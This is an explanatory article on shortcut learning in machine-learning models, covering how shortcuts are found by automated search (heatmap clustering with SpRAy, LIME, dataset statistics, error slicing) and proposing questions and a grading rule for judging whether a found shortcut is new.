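# Shortcuts in learned models that were first revealed by automated search

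## Shortcuts and the ways of looking for them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on a model's training and test data but relies on a cue unrelated to the intended task. A network meant to recognise cows may respond to grass, because most photographs of cows include grass. It then does well on ordinary pictures but fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects failures of this sort from image recognition, language processing and game playing, and argues that many of them have the same underlying cause. In one example, a program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

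Researchers also discuss the problem in terms of spurious correlations, confounders, and Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic around 1900 but took its answers from the questioner's reactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes spurious correlations, which exist in the data whether or not a model uses them, from shortcuts, which arise only when a model bases its decisions on such correlations.

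People found most recorded shortcuts because they already suspected them. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) note that discoveries in text datasets have typically begun with someone's intuition about a particular dataset. In fewer cases, a program ranked or grouped candidate cues without being told which cue to look for, and a person reading its output noticed something odd.

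### Why a good test score proves little

Suppose a potato grower wants software that spots blight in a photograph of a leaf. Staff photograph healthy leaves in the field and diseased leaves on a grey laboratory bench, where the plant pathologist confirms the disease. They train a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a class) on a random 8,000 of the 10,000 pictures and keep the other 2,000 as a test. In 98 percent of the pictures, the background matches the label.

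The network could learn to look for the dark spots that blight causes, or it could learn the easier rule that a grey bench means blight. That rule gets about 1,960 of the 2,000 test pictures right. But on farms, where every leaf is in a field, the software labels nearly every blighted leaf healthy. The grey bench is a spurious feature, a cue that the model uses and that co-occurs with a class without being part of it.

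The test failed to catch this because a random split leaves the same accidental link between grey and blight in both the training and test pictures. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that dataset: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three give the same answers on test images from the same source. The network had learned position, but this became apparent only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to random guessing.

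A model that relies on a shortcut can score higher than one that doesn't when the test data comes from the same source as its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares sound classifiers trained on clean recordings with classifiers trained on recordings that carried a misleading context. When the test recordings had the same context, the classifiers trained with it found more of the target sounds in four of the five classes, so choosing models by that test would usually have favored them. They did worse in all five classes when the context was absent.

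*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer that the core part lacks, so P(answer | core, spurious) differs from P(answer | core). After deployment, the two probabilities are equal. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious part. This definition misses cases where the core part alone determines the answer. If the spots on the leaf settled the diagnosis completely, the bench, which is the spurious part, would add no information even in training, but a network could still rely on it. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition.

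Part of the difficulty is that no property of the data marks a cue as irrelevant, so somebody has to know what the task is. The survey illustrates this with a classifier that uses the background to tell land birds from water birds. The background is a spurious cue if the task is to name the kind of bird, but if the task is to name the habitat, the background is the right cue and the bird is the spurious one.

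The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks and water, from those that arise when people collect the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the water birds. Anyone can guess without examining the data that a model might use water to recognize ducks, but a grey bench or a signature is much harder to guess for someone who does not know how the pictures were collected.

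### Testing a suspicion

People usually look for a shortcut by guessing which cue the model might be using, then building a test on which that cue gives the wrong answer.

A challenge set is a collection of inputs made for this purpose. The best-known example comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models used three crude rules, the broadest being that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the rules give the wrong answer for half of them. Four models of the day, including the language model BERT, scored well on the ordinary test set. On the half where the rules fail, they mostly scored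 below 10 percent, where guessing would have given 50.

Contrast sets stay closer to the original data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked the people who know a dataset best to make small edits to items from its test set, usually changing the correct answer. Models did worse on the edited items in all ten datasets tested, by up to 25 percent. A behavioural checklist is broader and shallower. Its maker lists the abilities a model should have and writes a batch of simple queries for each.

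When a model fails one of these tests, people know roughly what went wrong, because they chose the cue themselves. But the tests can only find what somebody already suspected. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, raise this objection to earlier work on explaining model failures, which can miss a critical failure when the model uses a cue other than the ones people hypothesised. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since they do not expect even experts' intuition to find every gap in a dataset. They add that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right.

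Researchers can misjudge which cues a learner is using. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from animal psychology in which rats seemed to learn a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters assumed that the rats were solving the maze by sight, but the rats were smelling the paint. People who study neural networks are prone to the same assumption, and some of the cues that networks use are harder to imagine than paint fumes, such as high-frequency patterns in images that are almost invisible to the human eye. Even visible cues can escape attention, as a copyright tag on the horse pictures of a well-known image competition did for years.

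### Letting a search propose the cue

An automated search ranks, groups or generates candidate cues without anyone specifying which cue to look for. A person then reads the output. These searches use five kinds of data: heatmaps, internal features, dataset statistics, groups of errors and generated inputs.

A heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Each heatmap covers one input, so a search computes many and clusters the similar ones. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, interpret each cluster as one strategy the model has learned. Heatmaps can show where in the input the evidence was, but not which property of that region mattered, and they don't show cues that have no location. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the highlighted region covered both a cougar and some wires, and a further visualisation was needed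 to establish that the wires mattered rather than the cougar.

Internal features are quantities that a network computes between input and output. Some respond to things a person can name, such as flowers or fingers. Ranking these features by their contribution to a class can show what the network detects and gives weight to, but not whether it belongs to the object. For example, fingers contribute to the class "band aid", but a person has to recognize that a band aid can appear without fingers, such as in its box.

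A search of dataset statistics requires no model. It counts how often each word, phrase or other pattern occurs with each label, and lists the most lopsided patterns first. This can show that a cue predicts the label in the data, but not that any model uses the cue. For example, in *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They found that "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of the label "contradiction" about tenfold, but neither of the two models they trained on MNLI relied on this combination.

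Searches of the fourth kind group a model's errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that take a model and a set of labelled images and return a list of slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which the model makes unusually many errors. A slice can show where a model fails, but not a shortcut that leads to right answers. In the potato example, the grey rule is right 1,960 times, so a search through the errors would have only the 40 exceptions to work with.

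Finally, a program can generate new inputs, or alter existing ones, and record how the output changes. This can show that a particular change affects the output, but not how often the cue occurs in real data, and not always which part of the change was responsible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes one such method, by Wang and colleagues, which is fully automatic. It removes frequency bands from images one at a time and ranks them by how much the model's performance drops, so nobody needs to suspect a particular band beforehand.

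However, somebody had to decide to look at frequencies. A search can find only the kinds of cues it is designed to represent. Friedman and colleagues point out that earlier searches of text ranked single words and pairs of words. Such a search cannot represent "these two sentences share most of their words", which is one of the best-documented shortcuts in the field. Ravuru and Srivastava's method considers only patterns that a line of code can check, which rules out topic and style. A search therefore still requires a guess, but guessing the form a cue takes is much less demanding than guessing the cue itself.

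### From search output to finding

A search produces a finding only after three steps: surfacing, recognition and confirmation. The search surfaces a cue by showing it to a person, perhaps as a cluster of heatmaps or a list of words. A person recognises the cue by seeing what it is and putting it into words. Changing or isolating the cue then confirms that the model relies on it. Johnson and colleagues organise their study of slices in much the same way. Algorithms compute the slices, people write down a hypothesis about each, and the researchers check the hypotheses on new images.

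People carry out the recognition step in nearly every published case. Friedman and colleagues wrote the descriptions of their patterns themselves. Singla and Feizi paid crowd workers, five to a feature, to decide whether each internal feature showed the object or something else. Johnson and colleagues report that researchers who introduce new slice algorithms commonly look at the top few images of each slice and say what the images have in common, and that most never check whether the model really does badly on the group they describe. Some researchers have had another model write the descriptions, but the results were often nonsensical.

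Measuring a model's reliance on shortcuts has been automated further than recognizing them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) contrasts early work, in which people inspected clusters of heatmaps, with newer methods that automatically locate and quantify a model's reliance on a shortcut. These newer methods compare the model's heatmaps with those of a second model trained to predict the shortcut, so somebody must already know what the shortcut is.

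One exception is *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which claims to discover spurious correlations in image models from their internal concepts with no human annotation, and gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". Ravuru and Srivastava's method is a more fully documented exception. They give a language model batches of training sentences without the labels and ask it for surface patterns, each with a description in words and a line of code that tests for it, so each cue is already named when it is found. The patterns that survived statistical filtering on MNLI were mostly word overlap and negation, which researchers had described years before. The language model may have read about them, even though it was not shown the labels.

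Their confirmation step is more persuasive. For each pattern, a language model makes the smallest edit that removes the pattern and keeps the relation between the two sentences, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's prediction shifts. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can still change more than the pattern it targets, and the method removes patterns that occur together at the same time, so the measured shift is an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on six. Both had learned from the same sentences, so evidence that one model uses a pattern does not establish that another does, even when their training data is the same.

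## How to tell whether a search found something new

Researchers who introduce a search method usually illustrate it with a shortcut that the method "discovered". Sometimes nobody knew about the cue before. In other cases the cue had been in the literature for years, and the researchers mean only that their program found it without being told. Five questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. What did people suspect before the search, according to the literature, the dataset's documentation and the team's own notes?
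2. Did anyone give the search the cue itself, a list of concepts that included it, or neither?
3. Which steps did a program carry out, and which did a person: surfacing, recognition, confirmation?
4. Did anyone confirm the model's reliance with an intervention, by changing or isolating the cue and recording what the model then did?
5. Is the find a rediscovery, a new instance or a new kind?

### What people suspected and what the search received

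Before running a search, researchers should list the shortcuts that are already suspected, because the list is harder to reconstruct afterwards. Readers also learn little from a claim that a shortcut is new unless they know which list the researchers compared it with.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search on CivilComments-WILDS, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. The dataset also records whether a comment mentions any of eight groups, such as Muslims or Black people. The search returned ten patterns. Six contained words for these groups, and a seventh concerned racism and sexism. The researchers list the other three as novel, meaning absent from the dataset's identity labels. These are derogatory words such as "idiot", frequent use of "you", and interjections. Because the labels cover only identity groups, they would omit these patterns even if earlier researchers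 had noticed them. Only a search of the literature on toxicity classifiers could show whether they had.

An experiment may aim to rediscover known shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa for their work on sentence pairs because earlier research had established which cues each model uses, so they had known cues to check their results against. If a search finds the known cues, any unfamiliar ones it reports are more credible, but finding known cues isn't evidence that the search has found new ones.

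The next step is to check what the search was given. In concept activation methods, a person supplies the concepts and the program measures how much a model's prediction depends on each. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise that anyone who uses such a method to look for a shortcut must know the suspected concept ahead of time. When a program picks one concept out of a list of five hundred, its users learn which one mattered, but whoever wrote the list had already thought of the cue.

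A search that receives neither the cue nor a list may still get help, because people choose which inputs it examines and a language model's training data may already have described the cues the model proposes. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their search with a simple ranking of single words on the toxic comments. The ten top-ranked words were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. The language model's patterns covered six, although the model had no access to the identity labels. Part of that gain comes from patterns that can combine several words. Part may also come from training data that discussed prejudice in toxicity classifiers, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

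### Who did the work, and whether anyone confirmed it

Published descriptions often credit a method with every step from data to finding, so it helps to check who or what performed each one, including the step that removed the most candidates. On the sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava's language model proposed 625 patterns. Merging duplicates and repairing faulty code left 172, and the statistical stage cut these to ten, ranked by a score that favours patterns that are common and predict the label well. Such a score may favour cues that people already know, since common and highly predictive cues are also the easiest to notice. Readers looking for something new should probably look further down the list.

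A heatmap cannot replace an intervention. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmap methods sometimes indicate that a model relies on a cue it does not use. They measured reliance directly by adding the cue to inputs that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then calculating the share that switched to the cue's class. They treated a model as reliant on the cue if the share was above 0.85, and as free of it if the share was below 0.1.

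Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, gave a particularly thorough confirmation of a shortcut without using automated search. He examined a neural network that sorts recordings of ballroom music into seven dances and got 190 of 206 test recordings right. He analyzed the network's calculations and concluded that it could respond to timing but hardly to pitch. He then changed the pitch and speed of the recordings separately. Pitch changes of up to 16 percent had little effect. For speed, he altered each correctly classified recording in steps of 1 percent until the network got it wrong, and changes of at most 6 percent were enough to reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Small speed changes also corrected the 16 mistakes. Setting the tempo to about 130 beats per minute made the network label every cha-cha, jive and tango recording "tango".

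The pitch test matters as much as the speed test. Without it, a sceptic could say that any change to the sound confuses the network. Whether tempo is a shortcut depends on the task. Sturm takes the task to be recognising rhythmic patterns, which makes tempo a shortcut, because a cha-cha played slightly faster has the same pattern.

An intervention can mislead if it changes the right answer along with the cue. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed derogatory words from comments, BERT's estimated probability that the comment was toxic fell by about 67 percentage points, the largest effect of their ten patterns. But derogatory words are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. A comment without them may be harmless, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

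The two researchers reason in much the same way about film reviews. On two collections of reviews, their search found words such as "superb" and "worst" that had strong statistical links to the label. They had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns, and removing the pattern while keeping the review's sentiment had no significant effect on BERT for any of them. They had expected this, because words of praise and blame express the sentiment that the task measures. The argument applies equally to "idiot" in a toxic comment, so that find may not be a shortcut.

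One of the three patterns listed as novel may simply be the task itself rather than a shortcut. Removing another, interjections, while leaving the other patterns in place had no statistically significant effect on BERT. Frequent use of "you" is the most promising of the three.

### Three grades, and a rule for dividing kinds

A finding is a rediscovery if the cue was already documented for the same class or dataset. It is a new instance if the cue is of a documented kind but nobody had reported it for that class or dataset. It is a new kind if no documented kind covers it. Records made after the search do not count.

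These grades depend on how finely one divides shortcuts into kinds. A bird feeder that helps a model recognise hummingbirds may be a new instance, but it belongs to a known kind, "an object that accompanies the class". Researchers could call it a new kind by treating feeding equipment as a separate category, but if they grouped every shortcut under "anything that isn't the object", they could never find another kind. Without a fixed rule, researchers can choose the division after seeing the result, and those promoting a method have a reason to divide finely.

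Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers whether each highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, which people with no training in the field can answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from sampling. With some additions for text and sound, these two distinctions give a workable rule: two shortcuts are of the same kind if they have the same answers to both of the following questions.

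| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where is the cue? | A separate object; the background; a mark or border added to the input; a word or phrase; a match between parts of the input, such as two sentences that share words; a property of the whole input, such as length, brightness or tempo |
| Why does it accompany the class? | The two go together in the world; or the way people collected, wrote or labelled the data brought them together |

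The second answer is sometimes unclear. Hummingbirds visit feeders, but photographers also wait beside feeders because the birds come there. A useful test is whether the link would survive if other people gathered the data in a different way. The link between hummingbirds and feeders probably would, so the feeder is a separate object that accompanies the class in the world. The grey laboratory bench behind the blighted potato leaves would disappear from a dataset photographed on farms, so it is a background cue that came from data collection. The photographer's signature on pictures of water birds also came from data collection, but it is an added mark.

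Under this rule, "you" counts as a word that is associated with toxic comments in the real world, since people who insult someone tend to address them. Earlier work had already reported cues of the same kind in this dataset, namely the names of religious and ethnic groups. So "you" is at best a new instance of a known kind of cue, and it is a rediscovery if an earlier paper on these comments mentions it.

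Six places and two origins make only twelve kinds of cue, and a cue that fits none of them would be a thirteenth. This makes the rule conservative, because once a kind has one documented case, every later find of that kind is at most a new instance, however surprising it is. The grade also doesn't measure importance. A rediscovered cue in a medical system could matter far more than a new kind of cue in a dog-breed classifier. When two people disagree about a grade, they can use the rule to find out which answer they disagree about.

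### Hindsight and recorded guesses

People often confuse the claim that nobody had written about a shortcut with the claim that nobody would have guessed it. The first can be checked years later because documents have dates. One earlier paper refutes it, and a careful search that finds no such paper supports it, though someone may have known about the shortcut and never published it.

The second claim concerns what people would have thought, which they rarely record. Asking them afterwards doesn't work well, because knowing a result changes how predictable it seems. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, note that researchers judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic way to record what the field believed beforehand. In a passage quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*,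 they add that people usually assess novelty once they know the results, when hindsight bias has set in. Guesses from newcomers who haven't heard the result would not show what the original team would have guessed.

Experts may be wrong when they say they could have predicted a result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), language processing researchers tried to predict which idea had worked better in each of 45 pairs of research ideas from their own areas. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Guessing a shortcut is a different task and may well be easier, especially for someone who knows how the data was produced. But the result is a reason to ask for evidence when a reviewer dismisses a finding as obvious.

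According to *Predict science to improve science*, predictions collected in advance let researchers confirm that a result was unexpected. Collecting them for a shortcut search takes perhaps an hour. Before anyone opens the output, each person who knows the data writes a dated list of the cues the model might be using for each class. Guesses from people who took the photographs or wrote the labelling instructions are especially useful. Afterwards, somebody who made no guesses compares the lists with the shortcuts the search found.

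Guesses should be specific. "Snow behind the wolves" is a guess about a cue, but "something in the background" would match many finds and should count only as a guess about the kind of cue. A list of guesses shows only what its writers thought of in the time they had. If none of them named the cue, the team can report that six people who knew the data failed to guess it, but not that nobody would have guessed it.

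A language model might supply expectations with less effort than asking experts. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) describes a method that prompts a language model to predict how strongly two variables correlate, then uses the prediction in place of an expert's expectation to pick out correlations that deserve attention. The same method could be tried on suspected shortcuts. However, the model may have memorised the answer, a risk the paper also examines for its own correlations. If the model's training data described a shortcut, its prediction will reflect hindsight.

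### The wolf and the husky

A widely cited example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows why these questions are worth asking. The paper introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. LIME divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to these results, counting variants close to the original most, and displays the patches with the largest weights. In the example, a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and the patches LIME displayed were snow.

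Researchers often cite the finding that an image model relied on snow to identify wolves as a discovery. Adebayo and colleagues, for instance, list it among the demonstrations that make explanation methods look effective at detecting shortcuts. They write that Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show this reliance in Inception-V3, an image network from Google.

In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues say they deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to test whether people could spot the problem. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which took its inputs from an early layer of Inception. Elsewhere in the paper, they applied LIME to Inception's own predictions and found that the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one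 because of its fretboard, which they considered reasonable.

The experimenters had chosen the cue themselves, so they knew about it before the search. Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations and said how they thought the classifier worked. Twelve of them already suspected the cue, mentioning snow or the background along with other possibilities.

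Nobody told LIME to look for snow, but the people who chose the ten pictures knew about it. They included one wolf without snow and one husky with snow, both misclassified. The LIME paper describes an automatic procedure for choosing which examples to show, but only for text, and leaves the choice of images to future work. LIME highlighted patches of the pictures, and the students had to recognise what the patches showed. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 students named the snow or the background, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

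Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on 60 further pictures. It answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but they did not edit the snow out of a picture and test it again. Their description also leaves open whether the cue was snow or just brightness in the lower part of the image, so a student who said "snow" may have been slightly wrong.

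Because the shortcut was planted, it gets none of the three grades, and the study belongs with others that plant shortcuts to test whether people notice them. It is still a good example of recording guesses beforehand. If the researchers had questioned the students only after the explanations, they would have reported that 25 of 27 saw the problem, and nobody would know that twelve had already thought of it.

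The same paper contains a better candidate for a discovery. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a well-known collection of newsgroup posts to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on the test set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. These words came from the message headers. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters instead.

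In this case nobody had planted the shortcut, and an experiment supports the finding. The researchers removed many of the suspect words, retrained the classifier and tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects. The retrained version got 69.0 percent right and the original 57.3 percent, although the original had done better on the newsgroup test. Because the researchers removed many words at once, the result confirms that the original relied on the words as a group, but not that it relied on "Posting" in particular.

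The grade is harder to settle. Under the rule above, the cue is a word that data collection linked to the class. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study whose subjects didn't notice the problem even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes, and they add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with the same flaw. Both suggest the cue was easy to miss. But they don't say what they knew about the headers before they ran LIME, so we can't tell from their paper alone whether this was a new instance or a rediscovery.

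## Clustered heatmaps: the horse source tag and the aeroplane border

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to test whether programs can recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses and aeroplanes. They had used it for years before anyone reported that many of the horse photographs carry a photographer's tag. Researchers found the tag in 2015 by reading heatmaps one at a time. In 2019, a program that clusters heatmaps found it again and led the same researchers to a shortcut in the aeroplane photographs that they had missed.

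### The tag that people found by eye

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) set out to measure how much two image classifiers relied on an object's surroundings. One was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, which the team trained further on the much smaller PASCAL VOC collection. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that measures small overlapping patches of a picture and summarises how they differ from a stock of typical patterns. It summarises different areas of the picture separately, so it can learn that something in the bottom left corner matters.

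The network was better overall. Its mean average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards a classifier for ranking the right pictures first) was 72.12, against 59.99 for the other classifier. It led by about 25 points on sheep, but the two were nearly level on horses, at 81.60 and 80.45. Anyone comparing the horse scores would have concluded that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

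On a horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse, but almost all of the heat in the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmap lay in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The corner still stood out when the researchers averaged the heatmaps over a sample of horse pictures, so the pattern was not limited to one photograph. Erasing the tag completely changed the Fisher-vector heatmap but barely changed the network's.

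A program drew these heatmaps but didn't rank or group them. People read them and noticed the corner with the source tag. The 2015 discovery therefore doesn't count as a success for automated search, but it means the tag was already known before any later search of the same pictures.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method takes the model's output for one class and passes it back through the model, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron splits the relevance it holds among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a neuron holds 6 units of relevance, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activity. They then receive 4 units and 2 units. In general,

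R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where R_i is the relevance of neuron i and z_ij is its contribution to neuron j in the next layer. Each neuron passes on exactly what it received, so the relevances of all the pixels sum to the model's output. A pixel can also have negative relevance, which means that it counted against the class.

The sum rule lets people read each region's relevance as its share of the score. It doesn't guarantee that the shares are right, since a method that spread the score evenly over all the pixels would also obey it. The Fisher-vector heatmaps obeyed the rule only approximately, because Bach and colleagues added a constant that absorbs or creates a little relevance. Without it, some of the sums in the denominator would have been close enough to zero to produce extreme values.

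They kept this version because it did best in a separate test. They replaced parts of each picture with random content, starting with the most relevant parts, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. The score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order.

### From many heatmaps to a few clusters

Reading heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a class so that a person can look at a few from each group. It has six steps:

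1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. (Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.)
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. The matrix W records a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where D lists how many links each heatmap has. These numbers describe how well the graph holds together.
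5. Sort the eigenvalues from the smallest up and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the estimated number of clusters.
6. Inspect the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

A small example shows why the fifth step works. If six heatmaps form two groups of three, and each heatmap is linked only to the other two in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Each separate group contributes one zero, and the jump after the second value indicates two clusters. If a single link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains because the graph is now connected, but the jump still comes after the second value.

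Real heatmaps usually resemble the joined groups, and if the groups overlap heavily, the jump disappears. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled L to make classes of different sizes comparable, so they could rank all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue. A low value means that the class's heatmaps almost split into separate groups, which makes the class worth inspecting.

Other clustering methods might have worked as well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the SpRAy paper gives no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering, and suggests that the method's ability to handle irregularly shaped clusters may have been a factor.

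### What the search returned for horses

For the Fisher-vector classifier, "horse" came first in the ranking. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies among its heatmaps:

- a horse and rider
- the source tag in upright pictures
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- the source tag in wide pictures

The tag probably produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag sits in a different place in each picture format. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of cues.

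The researchers also clustered the photographs and the neural network's heatmaps. In both cases the eigenvalues indicated a single cluster. The tag covers so few pixels that it stood out only in the heatmaps of a model that used it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produced this summary of strategies without any human interaction. That is true of the grouping, but a person still had to recognise the tag, and the team already knew about it, since all five people who wrote the 2015 paper also worked on the 2019 one. Under the grading rule, SpRAy's find is a rediscovery, though it was a useful check that the method can find a known shortcut.

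About a fifth of the horse pictures carry the tag, and there is good evidence that the classifier relied on it. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer classified it as a horse. It also classified a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse once they had pasted the tag onto it.

Besides editing individual pictures, the researchers compared groups of test pictures. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison alone would be weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, since the tagged pictures came from one horse-themed website and may be alike in other ways, but it is convincing together with the edits.

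A tag on a fifth of the pictures can't explain a score of 80. Many of the other horse pictures were taken at competitions, and in those the classifier appears to have used the hurdles, which are objects that accompany horses. The 2015 paper discusses only the tag for this class, so SpRAy seems to have found the hurdle shortcut first.

The evidence that hurdles are a shortcut is weaker, because it rests mostly on heatmaps and includes no test with the hurdles removed. Both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles. For the network, Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to the horse's pose, since its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdle itself.

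Other results showed what the team already knew. "Boat" ranked second because the Fisher-vector classifier used water to identify boats, which Bach and colleagues had reported in 2015. The team also ran SpRAy on recordings of networks playing two Atari games, and the clusters matched phases of play the team had already described from watching the games and reading heatmaps.

### The aeroplane border

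The more important finding concerned the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. It accepted only square inputs, so the team scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the edge pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes in flight often have clear sky along the top and bottom edges, so the strips became smooth blue bands. A photograph of a street or a living room would produce streaks instead.

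The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps. The researchers looked at the clusters and found a small one in which the heat lay along the top and bottom borders. They had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the pattern.

One likely reason is that the network usually relied on the aeroplane itself. In 2015 the team compared the average relevance outside and inside each object's bounding box, and "aeroplane" was among the classes for which the network used the surroundings least. An average over a class can hide a small group of pictures that the model treats differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes.

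It also helped that the people reading the clusters had prepared the pictures themselves. Someone who had downloaded the finished model might have seen the same heatmaps and concluded that the model was relying on the sky.

To confirm the shortcut, the researchers compared the original padding with five alternatives: mirrored picture content, random noise, a random plain colour, sky blue, and cropping the picture to avoid padding. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping did.

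Noise might disrupt any network, so the results on pictures without aeroplanes are more persuasive. Padding those pictures with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The researchers then separated about 3,800 wide pictures, which are padded at the top and bottom, from about 900 tall ones, which are padded at the sides. Plain strips had a larger effect at the top and bottom, where an aeroplane photograph would show sky.

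These tests show that the border affects the score. But they measure only the average change, not how often the border would change the network's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the model might raise many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at the sky.

The aeroplane border was added to the input, and the way people prepared the data linked it to the class. Both are also true of the horse tag, so under the grading rule the border is a new instance of the same kind of shortcut. That grade seems better than "rediscovery" because the network responded to plain strips on pictures of other things, where there was no blue sky to extend. If the cue were really sky, the find would be close to a rediscovery, because Bach and colleagues had already reported that the Fisher-vector classifier used sky to recognise aeroplanes.

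### A thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes by eye, but the commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million pictures. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) automated the comparison with a separability score. For each class, they clustered the heatmaps in several ways and measured the distance between clusters relative to the spread within them. A high average score meant the class contained clearly distinct groups of heatmaps.

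To check the ranking, the researchers looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a likely shortcut. Within the top 20, the score was good at separating classes with a likely shortcut from those without, but in the other two groups it did little better than chance. They conclude that a high score strongly indicates a shortcut, but a low score doesn't rule one out.

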